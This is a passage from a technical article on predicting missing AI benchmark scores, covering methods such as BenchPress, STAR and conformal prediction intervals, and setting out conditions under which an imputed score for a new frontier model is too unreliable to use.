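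The best agents came in a little below their forecast. By the start of 2026, the highest score a major developer had reported was 82.0%, from Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra parallel attempts at each task. The simple-agent forecast of 54% seems to have been much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the tasks when the maintainers of SWE-bench ran it in a minimal agent that has only a command line. The comparison is inexact because the setup and its limits differ from those in the forecast. Still, the forecast implied a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, and the actual gap was about 8, so newer models apparently needed much less help from the software around them.

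Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to models that predate reasoning training. This may explain the error for simple agents, but not why the best agents fell short of 87%.

Part of that shortfall may come from the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. The Decoder covered it in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these could score at most 84%, but the forecast's curve assumed that 100% was reachable. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up. Epoch AI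 rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. A forecast error of 5 points on this test is therefore weak evidence about how well the method predicts programming ability.

The same study forecast that simple agents would score 55% and the best agents 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. For RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering, its central forecast was that agents would match the experts around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

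### What a language model can infer from names

A language model is trained on text about many benchmarks and earlier models, which may include information that isn't in the score matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by asking GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores that BenchPress predicted. For each hidden score, the prompt listed the target model's known scores and five similar models that had a score on the target benchmark. One version of the prompt used the real names of models and benchmarks, and the other used labels such as "Benchmark A".

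| Predictor | Median absolute error (points) | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with real names | 3.5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 without names | 4.7 | 7.9% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 7.8% |

Without names, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress. With them, its error fell by a quarter.

Names could help GPT-5.5 use information from its training data. That data may show that two benchmarks both test mathematics, which BenchPress can only infer from correlations. It may also include a model's reputation or the hidden score itself. About four fifths of the scores in the matrix come from developers' own documents, which are public and widely discussed, so some of these scores were probably in the training data.

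A small amount of memorization could explain the whole difference. Suppose GPT-5.5 remembered some of the hidden scores exactly and predicted the rest no better than it did without names. Remembering 16% of the scores would lower the median error from 4.7 to 3.5 points if the errors follow an exponential distribution, and remembering 19% would do the same if they are half-normal. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 remembered that many, but a few well-known results would be enough.

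GPT-5.5 can't have memorized the scores or learned the reputation of a model released after its training ended. Knowledge of the benchmarks would still help, and the model's name might reveal that it is the successor to a familiar one. The published test can't show how much of the gain would remain, because it hid model and benchmark names together. A version with real benchmark names and disguised model names would separate their effects. A more direct test would ask GPT-5.5 to predict scores for models released after its training data ends.

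### STAR: retrieved documents and reasoning

*STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) combines a statistical prediction with an adjustment by a language model. The system looks up information about each new model instead of relying on what the language model learned in training.

The system first searches Google, Hugging Face (a site that hosts models and their documentation) and arXiv for text about the model and the benchmark. To keep the answers out, it uses only documents from within eight days of the model's release and removes any benchmark scores. An embedding model then turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a low-rank method uses these lists alongside the known scores:

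$$\hat{R}_{mn} = (U_m + g_m X)\cdot(V_n + h_n Y)$$

$U_m$ and $V_n$ are the hidden numbers for model $m$ and benchmark $n$, as in ordinary low-rank completion. The lists $g_m$ and $h_n$ come from the text, and $X$ and $Y$ are weights that the method learns. If a model has no scores, the penalty keeps $U_m$ near zero, so its prediction depends on $g_m X$. The method therefore pulls a new model's predicted scores toward those of models with similar descriptions, rather than toward the average of all models.

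A language model, GPT-5.1 in the main tests, then compares the estimate with scores from the same model family and from models of similar ability. It proposes an adjustment $\Delta$ and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and the final prediction is $\hat{R}_{mn} + c\Delta$. For InternVL3-78B on MMBench, an image-understanding test, the statistical estimate was 95.65. The previous version in the family had scored 88.4, and models of similar size 86.8 to 88.2. The adjustment lowered the prediction to 88.65, 0.15 points from the true score.

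Wang and colleagues did test STAR on newer models, but only vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their table has 285 models and 28 benchmarks. The 194 models from before January 2025 kept all their scores, and the researchers hid between 40% and 95% of the scores of the 91 newer ones. They give GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, so it shouldn't have remembered the newer models' results. The average absolute errors were:

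| Share of scores hidden | Scores left per newer model (approximate) | Matrix factorization | With text features | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 7 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Wang and colleagues give 1.4 scores per model for the last row, which is 5% of 28 and assumes that every newer model had results on all 28 benchmarks. Their counts of hidden scores imply about 0.9, so some models probably had none. STAR beat matrix factorization by 2.5 points in that row, compared with about 1 point when each model had ten scores.

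The headline gain of 14.46% overstates the improvement. It is measured on a "total score" that subtracts the average prediction error from an average of ranking measures, so a percentage change in it has no clear meaning. The baseline is also a published matrix factorization method with an error of 8.2 points, while the researchers' own version without text had an error of 7.2. Adding text features to that version reduced the error by 0.7 points, and the language model's adjustment reduced it by another 0.8.

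The adjustment depended on the retrieved documents. Without them, the language model raised the error of the statistical predictions from 6.5 to 6.9 points. A method that used a language model and a description of the benchmark, with no statistical estimate, was off by 16.6 points, compared with 13.0 for guessing the same number for every score. Language models therefore don't seem able to reliably predict a new model's scores from general knowledge alone. The retrieved text may also hint at the answers, since an announcement can claim that a model beats a named rival without giving scores.

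In another test, closer to the problem of frontier models, Wang and colleagues removed all the scores of the 20 best-performing models and predicted them. Matrix factorization missed by 12.4 points on average, the version with text features by 8.9, and STAR by 7.8. So outside information removed more than a third of the error when none of a model's scores were known. They chose these models by performance rather than release date, so weaker models from the same families may have remained in the table.

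Outside information can also make predictions worse for a new kind of model. When the researchers removed all ten mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, the text features raised the error from 8.6 to 9.6 points. The method had learned to interpret descriptions using only models with a different design. The language model's adjustment brought the error down to 7.7, but the test was small.

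The adjustment can also be in the right direction but the wrong size. AKI-4B was Sony's first vision-language model, and the language model correctly predicted that it would do poorly on CCBench, a test of Chinese cultural knowledge. It lowered the predicted score by 6 points to about 41%, but the true score was 25.7%. A technical report can show that a model is likely to be weak in some area, but without a similar model for comparison, the size of the weakness is still a guess.

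## When an imputed frontier score should not be used

An imputed score is most useful when the user can judge its reliability without running the benchmark, so BenchPress also estimates the error of each prediction. These estimates separate good predictions from bad ones when a familiar model is missing a score. But BenchPress learns them from its past errors, so its predictions for a new frontier model can be far off even when the estimated error is low.

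### How a method rates its own predictions

Zeng and Papailiopoulos train a small neural network to estimate how far off each BenchPress prediction will be. The network outputs a risk score based on two kinds of evidence.

One sign that an imputed score is risky to use is disagreement among predictors. The more the predictions differ, the higher the risk. The comparison covers BenchPress, versions of it with a weaker or stronger penalty, and 12 other methods that also fill every cell.

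The other is how much the known scores in the matrix support the imputed score. The network receives the number of known scores for the model and for the benchmark, their median scores, and the spread of the benchmark's scores. It also receives the model's correlation with its closest peer, the number of benchmarks the two share, and the benchmark's correlation with its closest neighbor.

They then sorted the hidden scores by risk and measured the median error among the most trusted predictions:

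| Predictions kept | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |
| All | 4.63 |

These figures imply a median error of about 9 points for the least trusted 40% of predictions if the errors in each band follow an exponential distribution, and nearly the same if they are half-normal. So the risk score identifies the bad predictions, at least when the gaps are random.

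The 1.83-point error probably makes BenchPress look more informative about those cells than it is. Errors in points are small wherever scores bunch together, as they do near the ceiling, and the network has access to each benchmark's median and spread. Guessing the benchmark's average may also work well on many of the most trusted cells.

The network may also have been trained on errors from the same cells it was tested on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained it on all folds (random splits of the data) except the one under evaluation. But the folds contain about 20,000 test predictions for only 2,604 scores, so a typical score appears in about eight folds. Unless they removed these repeats, the network had often been trained on BenchPress's error for the same cell in another fold, which would not be possible for a new model.

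### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a prediction interval. Suppose a method has made 19 predictions, the true scores are now known, and the 18th smallest absolute error is 8 points. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 8 points, so the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 8 points.

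The argument holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the prediction method doesn't have to be accurate.

BenchPress adjusts the width for each cell. For every past prediction, it divides the absolute error by the risk score $r$, and it takes the 90th percentile $q$ of these ratios. The interval for a new prediction $\hat{s}$ is then

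$$\hat{s} \pm q\,r$$

If $q$ is 2.5, a cell with a risk of 3 gets an interval of ±7.5 points and a cell with a risk of 8 gets ±20. The reported widths are 19.6 points for 80% intervals, 27.0 for 90% and 35.4 for 95%. The 90% intervals are 27.4 points wide with disagreement alone, so combining the two kinds of evidence barely narrows them.

These intervals work as intended when scores are missing at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many scores BenchPress was given from each of 23 well-covered benchmarks. The 80% intervals narrowed from 32.3 points with 5 scores to 23.0 with 20, and they contained the true score about 80% of the time throughout. Each benchmark's intervals were calibrated on the other benchmarks, which is a fair test for a new benchmark, but the models were the same in every case.

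### Why the intervals miss a new model

Suppose a method's past errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points, where an error is the true score minus the predicted one. An interval of ±8.2 points then covers 90% of them. A new frontier model may have errors with a different center and a wider spread, but the interval stays the same:

| Errors on the new model | True scores inside ±8.2 |
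|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 5 (as before) | 90% |
| Mean 0, SD 7 | 76% |
| Mean 6, SD 5 | 67% |
| Mean 6, SD 7 | 60% |

In the last case, 38% of the true scores lie above the interval and only 2% lie below it. The misses are therefore mostly underestimates, which is the dangerous kind of error when checking whether a model stays under a danger threshold. The interval would have to be about ±15 points to restore 90% coverage.

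The release test gives a rough idea of how much coverage the intervals lose on new models. After the correction for seed scores, BenchPress's median error on new releases with five seeds was about a third larger than on random gaps. If all its errors grew in that proportion and the intervals kept their width, a 90% interval would contain about 80% of the true scores. With one seed, it would contain roughly 57% to 67%. The risk score should widen the intervals somewhat for a model with few known scores, so coverage may drop less than this. BenchPress calibrates the intervals on random folds of the matrix, without regard to release date, and describes this reliability layer as a practical add-on.

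Good average coverage can also hide the problem. If intervals contained only 60% of the true scores for 10 of the 84 models and 94% for the other 74, average coverage would still be about 90%. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops intervals that keep their coverage for subgroups and shifts the user chooses in advance. These would help with frontier models if the past data included enough prediction errors for models that were at the frontier when the method predicted their scores.

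Drift over time causes similar problems in other fields. In a real-data example in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch. A version for non-exchangeable data kept coverage close to the target.

Another repair gives more weight to past errors on cases that resemble the new one. If reasoning models account for 10% of past errors but 50% of the new cases, each of their errors counts five times. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that this restores valid intervals if the weights are known or can be estimated accurately from a large sample of new cases, but a single new model is a very small sample. And if no past model was as strong as the new one, there are no comparable errors to reweight.

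The weighting also assumes covariate shift, which *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs but not in the relationship between inputs and outcome. Reasoning training changed that relationship, as in the earlier example with a knowledge benchmark and a mathematics benchmark.

The most direct fix is to replay past releases, predicting each one's scores from the models available on its release date and recording how far off the predictions were on average. The 27 releases in the existing test would give 27 average errors. A 90% bound for the next release would be the second largest of these, so it would depend heavily on one or two difficult models. It would still assume that the next release is no more unusual than those 27.

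### Predictors that agree and are wrong

Disagreement among predictors can reveal a mistake only if some of them avoid it. The 12 outside methods in the BenchPress comparison all learn from the same rows. Nine are low-rank methods, and three average the scores of the most similar models.

In the knowledge and mathematics example, a regression on the four older models predicts 50% for the reasoning model's mathematics score. The offset method gives the same 50%, and so does copying the older model with the same knowledge score. The three predictions therefore have zero spread, but the true score is 95%.

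The matrix-support evidence would be reassuring too, because knowledge and mathematics have a correlation of 1 among the older models. The peer correlation also has a weakness, which is that it ignores level. If a new model beats an old one by exactly 2 logits on every benchmark, their correlation is 1, even though the new model may be far outside the old range. Any two models that share only two benchmarks have a correlation of 1 or −1 unless one of them has identical scores on both. The network also receives the number of shared benchmarks as input, so it can learn to discount correlations based on only two.

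The risk score may even be lower for a model stronger than all earlier ones. Models with high median scores were easier to predict in the May 2026 matrix, and the network takes the median score as an input, so it has probably learned to assign low risk to high-scoring models.

Disagreement between predictors is more informative when one of them uses information from outside the matrix. If a forecast based on the release date or a technical report is far from the low-rank estimate, at least one of them is wrong, and it's worth running the benchmark to find out which.

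### Seed scores near the ceiling

Seeds can also mislead when they are too high. Inverting the ECI equation gives a model's capability from a single score $s$, written as a fraction:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the noise in the score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, the resulting uncertainty in the capability is about

$$\sigma_C = \frac{\sigma_s}{\alpha\,s(1-s)}$$

The product $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so the same noise causes about five times as much uncertainty at 95%.

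Before GPT-6 Astra came out, a toy model built on Epoch AI's public code estimated capability from FrontierMath Tier 4 scores, assuming the same amount of noise at every score. A score of 50% implied a capability of 161.6 ± 0.75 on the ECI scale, and a score of 95% implied 176 ± 4. Those values correspond to a slope of about 0.2 logits per ECI point.

Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected problem set, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. The same curve would convert that score to a capability of about 180 ± 8. Epoch AI estimates Astra's capability at 167, using its results across many benchmarks. The 13-point difference equals almost a year of progress at the recent rate.

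The slope is one likely reason. Tier 4 scores rose by roughly 0.4 logits per index point over the 14 months to September, twice the toy model's slope, and with that slope Astra's score implies an index of about 171. The change in the problem set may also have contributed. The ± 8 is probably too wide, because scores vary less near 100% than in the middle of the range, but the central estimate is fragile regardless of the noise.

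With 43 problems, going from 41 correct to 42 raises the toy model's estimate by 3.5 points, while going from 21 to 22 raises it by less than half a point. If all 43 were correct, there would be no finite estimate.

An error in a model's estimated capability affects every score imputed from it. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.2, a capability of 176 predicts 55%, and a capability of 167 predicts 17%. Seed scores between about 20% and 80% are much safer, because the uncertainty in the capability estimate there is at most about 1.6 times its minimum. Anyone with only near-perfect seed scores for a frontier model should run a harder benchmark before imputing anything.

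### Conditions for rejecting an imputed score

Any one of the following is a good reason not to use an imputed score for a frontier model. The thresholds are judgment calls based on the published tests.

| Reason to reject | How to check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No close peer | No model with a score on the target benchmark has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the new one over five or more shared benchmarks | Removing peers above 0.95 raised BenchPress's errors (p = 0.004), as Zeng and Papailiopoulos found |
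| Few seed scores | Fewer than five, or all near 0% or 100% | The corrected median error on new releases is about 9.5 points with one seed and 6.1 to 6.5 with five |
| Seeds well above the old range | The new model clearly beats every older model that has a score on the target benchmark | Ridge regression's error rose from 2.7 to 12.8 points in Zhang and colleagues' test on stronger models |
| Target benchmark at the floor | No older model scores more than about 5 points above zero or the guessing rate | The offset formula predicted 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 for a very large lead, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness |
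| First model of its kind | No earlier model of that kind has a score on the target benchmark | Text features raised the error from 8.6 to 9.6 points when Wang and colleagues removed all mixture-of-experts models |
| Gap smaller than the error | The prediction is within about 13 points of the threshold or rival that matters | BenchPress ordered only about 56% of pairs closer than 5 points correctly, by a rough estimate |

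A shortage of seeds is the easiest of these problems to fix, because benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are good seeds and cheap to run. More seeds don't help much if every older model scores near zero on the target or if the new model is the first of its kind.

A model can pass the peer check by chance. Two unrelated sets of five scores have a correlation of 0.95 or more about once in 150 tries, so a search through 83 other models has a fair chance of finding a false peer. Ten shared benchmarks are therefore much better than five.

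Rejecting imputed scores for every model that sets a new record would be too strict. Only two of the 27 models in the release test, o3 and GPT-5, had a higher ECI than every earlier model when they came out. Each was about 2.5 points above the previous best in Epoch AI's table. With five seeds, their errors after the correction were about 7.1 and 5.3 points, one above and one below the median for all 27. A lead of that size doesn't seem to make prediction much harder, although two models are little evidence. The release test had no target as far ahead as Astra, which is about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5, or o1-preview, which was almost 6 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

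How much the last condition matters depends on the decision. Suppose a developer has to act if a model scores 60% or more on a test of dangerous skills, and imputation predicts 50%. If the errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 6.1 points, the true score has about a 13% chance of reaching the threshold. If predictions for this model are also 6 points too low on average, as in the example with the intervals, the chance is about 33%. That risk is far too high for a safety decision, but it might be acceptable for choosing which of two models to try first.

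Differences between frontier models are often smaller than the uncertainty about each one. In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, the top four models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were within 1.4 points of one another, and each had a 90% interval about 6 points wide.

On a benchmark whose difficulty equals Claude Fable 5's estimated capability, the curve predicts a score of 50%. The uncertainty in that capability estimate alone gives a range of 35% to 66% with a slope of 0.2, and 17% to 84% with a slope of 0.5. An imputed ranking of these four models on such a benchmark would therefore mean very little.

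### What to do instead

The best alternative is to run the benchmark with the harness and reasoning effort that the comparison calls for. If that costs too much, a random sample of the questions usually gives a usable estimate. About 38 questions give a 90% interval no wider than the ±13.5 points that BenchPress reports on average. That limit depends only on the sample size, so it also holds for a model unlike any earlier one. AIPW can make the estimate somewhat more precise if the older models' answers are available.

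Imputation has an advantage over direct testing on familiar models. BenchPress's most trusted predictions have a median error of 1.83 points, and matching that by testing a model that scores 80% would take roughly 220 random questions. There is no good reason to expect the same accuracy for a frontier model that meets one of the rejection conditions.

A random sample of questions is also useful when earlier models scored near zero on a benchmark. If the new model gets none of 50 right, its score on the whole benchmark is below about 6% with 95% confidence. If it gets five right, the earlier scores are no longer a guide, and the full run is probably worth paying for.

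Sampling is not always possible. Some benchmarks keep their questions private, so only the organization that runs them can draw a sample. Others, such as FrontierMath Tier 4 with its 43 problems, have so few tasks that a sample would be nearly the whole test. In those cases the cell should stay empty, with a note that nobody has run the model on the benchmark. Readers must be able to tell a blank from a zero, since a zero is a measured result.

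Anyone who publishes an imputed score should label it as an estimate and include its interval, the seed scores behind it and the date of the matrix. Imputed values should also stay out of the data for the next fit. They lie exactly on the pattern the method found, so including them would make the pattern look better supported than it is.

### How published indices treat missing scores

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from the benchmarks a model has results on and does not fill in the rest. A general score requires at least four results, and a domain score, such as one for mathematics, requires at least two in that domain. The cyber index includes benchmarks that the general one doesn't, so a model can have a cyber score without a general one, in which case the explorer shows "No General ECI".

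Epoch AI's chart of expected scores gives estimates for any benchmark but separates them from measurements. The curve shows the expected score at each level of capability, and the dots show actual results. The table of index values also gives a 90% interval for nearly every model. The exceptions include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which anchor the scale.

Leaving out missing scores introduces bias if developers mostly publish flattering results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and counters it with its own evaluations and independently run leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the underlying answers are the same.

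*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services adjusted for quality, also estimates each model's capability only from the scores that exist. It then carries the uncertainty into the final result. It draws many plausible sets of capabilities, computes the price index for each set, and combines the results with Rubin's rules. For $M$ draws, the total variance is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

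where $W$ is the average variance within a draw and $B$ is the variance between draws. If $B$ is large, the answer depends heavily on capabilities that the scores don't pin down. The same procedure would suit any analysis that uses imputed benchmark scores. It can only reflect the uncertainty in the assumed model, though, so draws from a low-rank fit to older models would still miss a new kind of skill.

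The price index also pulls its least precise capability estimates toward the average of models that entered the data in the same month. For a new frontier model, that average is a better starting point than the average of all past models, but it could still pull a standout release's estimate down toward those of small, cheap models that came out at the same time.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, is instead a fixed-weight average. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index averages nine evaluations, and the company doesn't publish results affected by persistent API failures. The index can't be computed until all nine results exist, unless other values replace the missing ones.

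The way a missing result is handled changes the total score. Suppose a model scores 50 on eight evaluations and would score 20 on the missing ninth, which has a 15% weight. The true total is 45.5. Counting the missing result as zero gives 42.5, and dropping it and rescaling the other weights gives 50. An imputed score of 30 gives 47, which is closer to the true total but looks like a measured one unless it is labeled.

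Artificial Analysis shows estimated totals on some model pages while its own evaluation is pending. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, copies the totals from those pages, including any estimates. An estimate copied into another table needs its label, or readers will take the number for a measurement.

Raschka is careful about other gaps in the gallery. After Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0 of the index, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with matching pages had a new total in early November 2026. He marked the others "N/A" for that version and kept their older scores in a separate field. In his own breakdown by category, a missing input makes the whole category "N/A", while a reported zero stays a zero.
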